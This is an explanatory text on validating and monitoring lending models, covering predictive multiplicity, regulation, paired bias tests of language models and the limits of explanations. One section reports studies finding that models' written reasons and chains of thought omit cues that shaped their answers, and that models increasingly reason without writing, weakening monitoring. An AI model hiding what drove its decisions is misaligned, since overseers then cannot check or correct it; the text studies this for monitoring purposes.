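Even if the lender knew every outcome, it might find the two models equally accurate. Many models can have similar overall accuracy but decide individual cases differently, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain that developers choose the training data, the type of model and its settings, and that different reasonable choices distribute the errors among different people. The two models can therefore disagree even if neither is faulty.

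Estimates vary for how many people get different predictions from comparable models. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 comparable decision trees on the COMPAS data about rearrests and found that 48% of people got different predictions from at least two of them. An exhaustive search produced more than two million trees and raised the figure to 52%. Adding models can raise this percentage but cannot lower it, because a person is counted if even one tree's prediction differs from the rest.

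Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less conflict in data from Catalan prisons. They built 78 scoring systems of similar accuracy and fairness to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison. Two systems picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%, although their weights varied widely. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo also prove a minimum for the average agreement among any set of models with given error rates. For 78 models that each err on 35% of people, about the rate of their basic scoring system, the minimum is 54%. The 78 systems agreed far more than that because they mostly made the same errors, so high agreement was again no sign of accuracy.

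The lender therefore needs to know how much disagreement is normal before it draws conclusions from 600 cases. It could train 20 challengers, each on a random resample of the same loans and with slightly different settings. If two challengers typically disagree on 5% of applicants, a 6% disagreement with the vendor's model is unremarkable. If they typically disagree on 1%, the vendor's model differs from them systematically. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that resampling matters because models trained on identical data agree misleadingly often.

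The same 20 challengers also help with individual cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues define a person's *conflict ratio* as the share of models in the smaller group, whether that group would approve or refuse. If 19 challengers would refuse and one would approve an applicant whom the vendor's model approved, the ratio is 1/20, or 0.05, and the approval deserves investigation. If 11 would refuse and nine would approve, the ratio is 0.45. A prediction from any model of this kind is then weak evidence about that person, and a loan officer should review the case. A ratio of zero is weaker evidence than a high one, because a comparable model outside the 20 may disagree.

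Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the comparable models assigns. Compared with the basic scoring system, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders flagged as risky from 43% to 28% among people released in 2019, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They justify the policy by the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. That argument is weaker for loans, because approving a borrower who then defaults also harms the borrower.

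### What US and Canadian regulators expect

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that had shaped how banks check their models. The agencies write that assessing theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. This supports using a challenger on a vendor's model. The agencies also describe comparing a vendor model's output with real outcomes, alongside monitoring, as sound practice, even when the bank can't see the code. They warn about the combined risk of models that rely on common data or assumptions, which applies to a challenger trained on the same loans as the production model.

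SR 26-2 does not set enforceable standards. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and announced plans to request information about banks' use of AI.

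Canada's *Guideline E-23*, from the federal financial regulator OSFI, is broader and more specific than SR 26-2. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and sets higher expectations for those with riskier models. It also covers AI models and models bought from vendors. Institutions should define in advance what counts as a breach of performance and have contingency plans in case a model deteriorates, fails or becomes unavailable. When they retire a model, they should keep it for a set period "as a benchmark or fallback". SR 26-2 contains no comparable instruction. Neither text requires a bank to run a challenger or specifies how much better a new model must be before it replaces the current one.

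### Promoting a challenger and keeping a fallback

The lender could use these rules to decide when to switch:

1. **Set the test in advance.** The lender writes down the measure, the period and the margin before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who trains 20 challengers and picks the winner will probably pick one that was lucky. The final comparison should use loans that played no part in training or choosing the challenger.

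2. **Don't promote on an alarm alone.** *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested systems that reset their model whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. In nearly all settings, many false alarms made the predictions worse. An alarm is a reason to compare the models, and the comparison decides whether to switch.

3. **State the result for refused applicants as a range.** In the example, the challenger gains 175 if its own 7% is right for the 250 and loses 50 if the production model's 16% is right. A cautious lender would run the random approvals before switching.

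4. **Check the effect on groups.** The lender reruns its stored postcode pairs on the challenger and compares approval rates. Since many models may be about equally accurate, it can look for one that treats groups more equally. Singh and Castillo reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to about 5 percentage points by searching among models within one point of their best result.

5. **Switch in stages.** The challenger might decide 5% of applications in the first month, then 25%, then all of them. The log must record which model made each decision.

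After the switch, the old model should keep running in shadow mode, with its version, data pipeline and thresholds intact. A lender that buys its model needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep the old version running. The lender can't wait for defaults before deciding whether to switch back, so it should base the decision on signs that appear within days, such as a jump in the approval rate, failed replays or a surge of overrides by loan officers. It should also practise switching back, because an untested fallback may fail when needed. Solozobov notes that quality checks at regulated institutions, on top of late outcomes, can stretch the time between suspecting a problem and confirming it to six months or more. The old model has already been approved, which is another reason to keep it ready.

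An old model doesn't protect against every fault. If the credit bureau sends wrong scores, both models will use them, so the lender needs a simpler plan, such as pausing automatic decisions near the threshold. If the economy has changed, the old model may be even more out of date than the new one. The switch also changes which outcomes the lender sees. The lender will start to learn whether people like the 250 repay, but it will stop getting outcomes for people like the 350 because it will now refuse them. It has to keep approving a few people like the 350 at random so that it can tell later whether the old model has become the better one again.

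## Monitoring a language model that makes decisions

The models discussed so far all turn a row of numbers into a score. Banks have also begun to use language models, which read and write ordinary text. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. In the survey, 82% said their organisations already used generative AI in decision-making, and 63% would accept a black box if it performed better than a model they could explain. Only 19% monitored their models for drift in real time. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, helped produce the survey. The 82% figure also does not distinguish between models that draft memos and models that refuse loans.

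Suppose the example lender replaces the vendor's tree-based model with a language model. Applicants now send bank statements and a letter. The language model reads these, writes a paragraph of reasons and ends with "approve" or "refuse". The lender still handles 10,000 applications a month and approves about 6,000.

### What changes when the input is text

The lender can no longer list the model's inputs. Income, once a single number in one field, may now appear in a payslip, a bank statement and a sentence of the letter, and a tester who changes one of these has to change all three, or the application will contradict itself. The letter also contains details that nobody chose as inputs, such as the applicant's name, spelling and school. Attribution software can treat every word as an input and delete words in turn, but deleting "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses the meaning,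 and a score divided among 800 words is hard to act on. Drift tests are easier to adapt to text. Another program can extract income and debt for the usual PSI, and a classifier trained to tell old applications from new ones can work on the text itself.

The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software picks each token from a list of candidates, each with a probability. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks a less likely one. Even a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most likely token, doesn't guarantee identical results. The lender may therefore approve an application and later refuse an identical one.

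If an application has a probability q of approval each time the model runs, two runs will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 2% when q is 0.99 and 50% when q is 0.5. If 3% of decisions differ between two runs, every application might be slightly unstable, or 6% might have a q of 0.5 while the rest never change. In the second case, chance decides the outcome for 600 people a month. The lender can find most of these applications by running every application five times, since one with a q of 0.5 gets the same decision all five times only about 6% of the time.

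### Telling a changed model from a noisy one

With the tree model, any difference in the nightly reruns of stored applications proved an unannounced change. A language model produces differences every night.

Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran one model ten times on the same 150 maths problems, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 10 of the 45 pairs of runs differed by three points or more. Someone who tested once before a vendor's update and once after it could easily have blamed the update for a drop of that size. A paired test, which counts the problems that switched between right and wrong, showed no significant difference between any two runs.

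Users often complain that a language model has got worse since its release. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) checked this for a model from the AI company Anthropic. NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, and such questions are poor for detecting a small change. NinjaHawk therefore kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got wrong and asked them every day.

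| Days | Correct | Change from the first ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 58.4% | – |
| 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 ± 1.8 points |
| 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 ± 1.8 points |

The ± figures are standard errors, so neither change is evidence of a real shift. This design has an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of about five points. If the other questions stay the same, five points on these 78 questions is less than 0.2 points across all 2,336, so the panel can detect a small overall change. Its weakness is that, because it contains only doubtful questions, it might miss an update that breaks something the model had always got right.

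The lender should therefore store clear cases as well as borderline ones. Suppose it reruns 500 clear approvals ten times afresh and gets no refusals in the 5,000 decisions. The true reversal rate is then probably below 0.06%, so the lender should expect less than one reversal a night, and five would mean that something had changed.

### Paired tests with a rerun control

The lender now wants to know whether an applicant's name affects the decision. With the old model, any reversal in a paired test came from the changed input. The language model reverses some decisions even when the input stays the same, so the test needs a *rerun control*, a set of applications that the lender submits twice without changes.

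The lender runs 2,000 applications through the model twice without changing them. It runs another 2,000 once unchanged and once with the applicant's name replaced by one common in an ethnic minority.

| | Decisions that differ | Approval, then refusal | Refusal, then approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application twice | 60 (3%) | 31 | 29 |
| Original, then new name | 80 (4%) | 52 | 28 |

Without the control, the lender might report that the name changed 80 decisions. But about 60 would have differed even if the name had no effect. The difference between the two rates is one percentage point, and its standard error is

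√(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0058

or 0.58 points. The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 9% of the time. That is not conclusive. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3% and 4%, the lender would need about 5,300 pairs of each kind.

The direction of the changes can be informative even when, as here, their total number proves little. If the name had no effect, the 80 changed decisions should split about evenly between lost and gained approvals, but 52 approvals were lost and 28 gained. McNemar's test gives (52 − 28)² / 80 = 7.2, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. The new name reduces approvals by a net 24, or 1.2 percentage points. If the name helped as many applicants as it hurt, only the comparison with the rerun control could reveal its effect.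 The lender should decide before the test which of the two results it will rely on, because picking the better one afterwards raises the chance of a false finding.

Testing only refused applications can make a change appear to help applicants when it has no effect, because a refused application can only stay refused or be approved. In the control, 29 of roughly 800 refusals (3.6%) became approvals when resubmitted unchanged. Someone who took only refusals, changed the name and counted approvals would therefore attribute dozens of approvals to the new name. To account for this, the test has to resubmit the original alongside the altered copy.

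The same problem affects individual complaints. Stewart's proposed right to test 50 altered applications works well if one reversal proves the point. With a language model, a single approval would be weak evidence, so a rejected person would have to use much of that allowance on repeats. If the model approved 4 of 20 identical copies of the original and 13 of 20 copies with a later graduation year, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

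Rewriting also changes more than the tester intends. Turning "I am a single mother" into "I am a single father" changes one word, but removing a two-year gap from a work history means rewriting several sentences, and the model may react to the new wording. As a second control, the tester can measure the effect of wording by rewriting the application without changing any facts and counting how often the decision reverses, much as *Compared to What?* does with its paraphrases. When testing names, it helps to use many from each group, since a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

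### Paired tests in lending, hiring and medicine

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on home loans. They took real US loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants. The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans.

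Adding an instruction to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates, but Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions work less well in realistic prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had models choose which job candidates to interview. Simple instructions against bias worked in bare test prompts. When they added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The gaps favoured women over men and Black over white candidates, whereas the racial gap in the mortgage test was in the opposite direction. The models also reacted to indirect cues, such as which college a candidate had attended.

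The result of a paired test applies only to the model and instructions tested. A lender that tests the model with a short prompt and then runs it with four pages of lending policy has tested a different decision system from the one it uses.

The largest of these tests, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. One version described only the medical facts, and the others added a label such as the patient's race, income or housing status. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary. The version without a label serves as each model's baseline, so the test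 can detect when a model treats two groups equally badly. The labels were explicit, though, and a real patient's notes may reveal the same facts less directly.

Vendors have since replaced most of the models in these three studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the models a lender would buy today behave. The study designs are still usable. The direction of the disparity differed between the mortgage and hiring results, which is a good reason not to assume in advance which group a model disadvantages.

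### Testing the stated reason

The lender's new model writes its own reasons, so an applicant gets a fluent paragraph about her debts, an apparent advantage over a list of SHAP values. But the paragraph is in effect another post-hoc explanation. The model produces it like any other text, and nothing forces it to match what determined the decision. If the model writes "refuse" before the reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the decision, though they might have if they came first.

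The lender can test the model's stated reasons by changing a factor they include, then one they omit, and comparing the effects. Suppose it collects 400 refusals in which the stated reason is high debt and the explanation does not mention a gap in the applicant's employment. It runs each application three more times, once unchanged, once with the debt reduced and once with the gap filled. It sets both factors to values typical of approved applicants, because comparing a small cut in debt with a complete repair of the work history would be unfair.

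| Change | Approved, out of 400 | Effect beyond the rerun control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 (4%) | – |
| Lower debt (cited) | 36 (9%) | 5 points |
| No employment gap (omitted) | 100 (25%) | 21 points |

Debt does affect the decision, since its five-point effect is nearly three standard errors. The stated reason is therefore true, but it is bad advice because the employment gap had about four times the effect. An applicant who spent two years paying off her debt would probably be refused again. A short explanation can't mention every factor, so the lender should worry most about omitted factors that have large effects or that it has no right to use.

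Research on whether language models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers began with simpler models. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a hidden cue favouring a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often and wrote plausible arguments for it. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations for answers that followed the cue, and only one mentioned it.

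Tests with a planted push show that explanations can leave out a cause, but they don't show which causes are left out in ordinary questions. To find out, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had a helper language model list the concepts in each question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and write realistic versions with one concept changed. They estimated how much each concept affected the answers and compared this with how often the explanations implied that it had an effect. They call explanations faithful if the concepts with the largest effects are also the ones cited most often. On questions about social stereotypes, some explanations hid the influence of bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answers. The lender's table makes the same comparison for two concepts. The method's weak point is the helper model, which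 may miss a concept or change two at once.

Newer models often write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer in two such models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance, as a rerun control does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, which is far more than one in 426 but still a minority. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in hiring, where a model's chain of thought gave no sign that a college affiliation had biased its choice.

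### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything. It may need to write out its work on a hard problem, just as most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. If it does, the text contains part of the actual work, and a reader can learn something from it.

Visible reasoning can serve as a monitoring signal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines the broader property of *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how far one can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, note that developers now commonly use one language model to review another's actions, its chain of thought or both. The lender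 could have a second model read all 10,000 chains of thought each month and pick out any that discuss an applicant's nationality, or that argue for approval but end in refusal.

This signal is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports declines in several properties that make models monitorable, including their need to write things down. AISI gave models maths problems, did not let them write any working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition student. Earlier models solved problems rated at up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Taylor and colleagues write that some of the properties they track are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

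In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. If so, this ability would tend to improve with each better base model, including the one in the lender's next update, even if the vendor doesn't aim for it.

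It is unclear how far this applies to credit, because the 6 and 40 minutes are estimates of how hard a maths problem is, and nobody has converted them into loan applications. A model that can decide without writing may also still write down what it considered. But a loan officer can assess a routine application in well under 40 minutes, so the lender has no good reason to assume that the model needs its chain of thought to reach a decision. Suspicious passages in the chain of thought are still worth investigating, but their absence is only weak evidence that the decision was fair. Reading the chain of thought should therefore not replace the paired tests, which depend only on the decisions.

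### The gap in US bank guidance

The Federal Reserve and other agencies left generative and agentic AI (AI that can take actions such as sending payments) out of SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on model risk. The guidance covers the lender's old tree model but not its language model, which makes the same decisions about the same people. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

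An article in American Banker accepts that the old rules suited language models badly and had slowed careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. It says bank examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors such a model, and that the bank won't know in advance what counts as a good answer.

On November 4, the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners. The title is a recent executive order's term for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC states that the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems and lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. Its sixteen components include performance monitoring, testing, and documentation and auditability, but none is devoted to explaining decisions. The OCC suggests classifying a use by its possible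 consequences, how much authority the bank hands over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafts. By these criteria, a model that refuses loans would presumably count as high-risk.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) is a law firm's summary of the framework's components. For monitoring, alarm thresholds may reflect the expected variation and how fast the system changes, and monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The model risk component mentions non-determinism and models that a vendor updates continuously. A rerun control and a nightly panel of stored applications would fit these descriptions well, although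 the summary mentions neither. The summary covers explanation more briefly. Explainability is one factor in rating a system's risk, and the compliance component acknowledges that opacity may make outcomes harder to explain. The wording throughout is permissive ("may"), and the framework sets no expectations for banks and creates no enforceable standards.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argues that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason and lets banks decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible. A colleague, Phillip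 Basil, added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. Basil's complaint seems overstated, since Morrison Foerster's summary includes a governance component under which the board "may" set limits and name accountable executives, though this too is optional.

Better Markets' complaint about explanations is stronger, but its remedy needs care. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. US lenders already have to give reasons for a refusal, and the OCC's framework doesn't change their legal duties. A language model can supply a reason for every refusal at almost no cost, but the experiments on stated reasons suggest that many would leave out something important. A guarantee would be more useful if lenders also had to test whether the reasons match the decisions. The group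 also proposes independent audits of lending models, which could include such tests.

Auditors would also have to test more than the applicant's name. If changing only the name changes decisions, the model is treating applicants differently because of their names. Marking down everyone with an employment gap applies the same rule to all applicants, but like a penalty for short job histories, it may fall more heavily on women, which US lawyers call *disparate impact*. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* quotes an OCC bulletin under which examiners "should no longer examine for disparate impact". OCC examiners would therefore not ask a national bank about such an effect, even if it were the largest one in the bank's own tests.

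## What inputs and outputs cannot show about a model

Every test described so far, on the tree model or the language model, covers a limited number of applications, and the lender has to infer from them how the model treats other applicants. Some limits on this inference follow from simple arithmetic, and researchers have proved others as theorems.

### What random tests miss

Suppose the lender draws 3,000 applications at random, has experts check the model's decision on each, and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of applications, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With 10,000 applicants a month, a rate just below 0.1% would still mean about ten failures a month.

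Random tests are much worse at finding rare triggers. If one application in a million sets off a fault, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 random tests is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the lender would need about three million tests, which is 25 years of applications. A fault this rare does little harm if it occurs at random, but far more if somebody can trigger it at will, as a broker could after discovering that a certain combination of details always gets approved.

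The 0.1% limit also holds only for the population the lender sampled. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 0.5% of applicants under 25 and nobody else. When they make up 10% of applicants, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and 3,000 random tests have a 22% chance of finding no failures. If their share then rises to 30%, the failure rate becomes 0.15%, above the limit the lender reported.

### When a directed search does better

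A tester who already suspects that the model fails for a particular group can draw the whole sample from that group. In a sample of 3,000 applicants under 25, the same fault would cause about 15 failures.

A tester can use changes in a model's risk score to search for a hidden fault. Suppose a lending model approves anyone with one particular combination of broker, job category and loan purpose, and each input has 100 possible values. Only one combination in a million triggers the fault. If each matching detail lowers the risk score a little, the tester can try all 100 brokers, keep the one with the lowest score, and do the same for the other two inputs, which takes 300 queries. If the score changes only when all three details match, the tester will need about half a million queries on average. A tester who sees only "approve" or "refuse" may have nothing to guide the search in either case.

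It also helps to know that the score can't change too quickly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a tester who wants to know whether changing an input by up to δ can move the score by ε or more. If the score moves by at most L per unit of input, any such effect must spread over a stretch of values about 2ε/L wide. The chance that n random queries find it is

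1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries have a 92% chance. But Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a tester who has to vary ten inputs together needs roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance, because each added input makes the affected region a smaller share of the search space. The example lender doesn't get even this guarantee, because a tree model's score can jump. For example, the model could treat debts between 14,990 and 15,010 differently from all others.

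### What an explanation rules out

An explanation seems to offer a way around these limits because it appears to describe how the model behaves near a case without anyone having to test all the neighbouring cases. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) worked out when an explanation does describe that behaviour.

Let f be the model, x₀ the applicant, and F the set of all models that the reader of the explanation considers possible. The applicant's score narrows F to the models that would give the same score:

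F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

The explanation E narrows it again, to the models that would also have the same explanation:

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

Now draw a random sample S of other applicants, and let F|S stand for all the lists of scores that models in F could give them. The explanation is *informative* if, for some sample size,

P(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

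The symbol ⊊ means "is contained in, but smaller than". There must be some chance of drawing a sample for which the explanation rules out a list of scores that the applicant's own score left open. If no sample size gives such a chance, the explanation is uninformative.

A reader can rule out some models and still learn nothing about how the model treats other people. A single decision tree has a flat score except where it jumps, so its slope at x₀ is almost always zero. Learning that the slope is zero rules out every tree that jumps exactly at x₀. But moving the jump very slightly in any of those trees can produce a tree that is not ruled out and gives all the sampled applicants the same scores as before.

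Günther and colleagues applied the definition to SHAP values, gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. A *gradient* is the slope of the score with respect to each input. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "debt ratio above 0.40 and income below 40,000", together with its *precision*, the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. A *weak* counterfactual is any case with a different decision, and a *strong* counterfactual is the closest such case.

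| Explanation | Broad class of models | Restricted class of models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uninformative for differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope, and for all polynomials | Informative if there are limits on both the slope and how fast it changes, or on a polynomial's degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Uninformative for trees of any depth | Informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
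| Anchor, precision below 100% | Uninformative for trees of any depth | Informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor, precision 100% | Informative for trees of any depth | Informative for trees up to a fixed depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Uninformative for trees of any depth and for continuous or differentiable functions | Informative for trees up to a fixed depth, and for functions with a limit on the slope if the counterfactual's score is also given |
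| Strong counterfactual | Informative for all three of these broad classes | Not part of the theorem |

The paper's abstract describes counterfactual explanations as uninformative on differentiable functions without specifying which kind, but the theorem applies only to weak ones. A weak counterfactual reveals the decision at a single point, while a strong one also guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. If a search finds a weak counterfactual in which the lender's refused applicant would be approved with a debt of 12,000, that alone doesn't rule out a refusal at 11,900 on a broad class of models.

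In practice, counterfactuals are almost always weak, because the software tries many changes without checking every closer case. Günther and colleagues show that even finding the smallest change to any single input is not enough, because this leaves out changes to several inputs at once.

The proofs for the other methods are similar. To fake a gradient, someone can change a model in a tiny area around the applicant and leave it the same everywhere else. SHAP values depend on scores far from the applicant, but only through the average score and the scores of cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If inputs are continuous, a random sample contains no such cases, so a deep enough tree can give the sampled people any scores and correct the average elsewhere. Real applicants often share values, such as three years in a job, so this proof doesn't apply directly to the lender's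 data.

The negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that the anchors don't overlap. However, the definition covers only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what many explanations make probable, which is usually what a monitoring team wants to know, so the lender's monthly summary of attributions may still be useful.

"Informative" is also a low standard. If each of the vendor's five hundred trees is three questions deep, a single tree with a depth of 1,500 could reproduce their combined score. SHAP is therefore formally informative about the vendor's model, provided that the lender knows the number of trees and their depth. But the proof relies on samples large enough to exhaust every branch of the single tree, which can have 2^1,500 branches. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient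 for a good explanation. They also conjecture that only models that are already simple can have useful explanations for every case, which is close to Rudin's reason for preferring readable models.

### How a limit on curvature helps

Suppose a model approves people with a score above 0, and an applicant has a score of 0.4. The explanation gives a slope of −1 in some direction, so the score is falling by 1 per unit of distance. The score would reach 0 at a distance of 0.4 if the slope stayed the same, but the explanation gives the slope only at the starting point.

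*Curvature* measures how fast the slope changes. If it is at most β, the score at distance t satisfies

0.4 − t − βt²/2 ≤ score ≤ 0.4 − t + βt²/2

With β = 1 and t = 0.6, the upper limit is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.18 = −0.02, so the score must be below 0 and the decision must have changed. The lower limit reaches 0 at a distance of about 0.34 and the upper limit at about 0.55, so the score first reaches 0 between those distances.

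With β = 2, the upper limit never falls below 0.15, so the decision might not change. In this example, the slope guarantees a change only if the curvature is below 1.25. Without a limit on curvature, the slope cannot show whether the decision will change, because the score could fall from 0.40 to 0.39 over a distance of 0.02 and then remain level.

A limit on the slope similarly makes a weak counterfactual more useful. If the score can change by at most 2 per unit and the counterfactual has a score of −0.2, everyone within 0.1 of the counterfactual must get the same decision.

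Queries alone can't prove these limits, because the score could bend sharply between any two tested points, so somebody has to supply them. A developer could build a model that respects a known limit, or report how stable the explanation is around the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Tree models have no useful slope, so a lender that uses one would need other facts, such as the number and depth of the trees.

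### Attributions and simple questions about behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using an input's attribution to infer how changing that input would affect the score can be no better than guessing. For example, a positive attribution for income may not show whether earning more would raise an applicant's risk score. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score. It is *linear* if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, both have these properties.

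Suppose a model's only input is income, and it predicts a risk of 13% for one applicant and 10% on average. The attribution to income must be +3 points, the difference between the two. Another model with the same two figures would give the same attribution, even if raising this applicant's income lowered the risk in one model and raised it in the other.

The theorem says that this can happen for any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, if the class of possible models is rich enough. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a score rises or falls with an input. Let *specificity* be the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable rising model, and *sensitivity* the same for the least favourable falling model. Then

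specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who is right at least 90% of the time about every rising model will be right at most 10% of the time about some falling model. A coin toss is right 50% of the time about either kind.

This is a worst case, and attributions might work better on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they tested whether attributions could predict if raising the input would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

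They tested only neural networks, and the theorem assumes models that can represent sloping lines, which trees can't do exactly. But the one-input example also works with steps, so the lender should be equally careful. Attributions answer such questions correctly for linear models, but a model doesn't have to be complex to cause trouble. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that attribute the score to groups of inputs.

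Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, as the lender does in its counterfactual probes.

### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants usually can't run such queries, and they may not trust the explanations, since a company can deliberately make them look harmless. Applicants could pool what they have received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much data this would take.

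An explanation here is a simple rule that applies within a region around the applicant. For example, the lender might tell an applicant that among people with a debt ratio between 0.38 and 0.46 and an income between 30,000 and 42,000, the model refuses those with a credit bureau score under 640. The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor chooses an acceptable level, γ, and tries to estimate the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of γ or more.

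The auditor sees only a random sample of applicants, with the decision and explanation each received. To check a rule, the auditor needs other applicants in the sample who fall within the region it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an audit requires more data when these regions are smaller, and that it can succeed if they are reasonably large.

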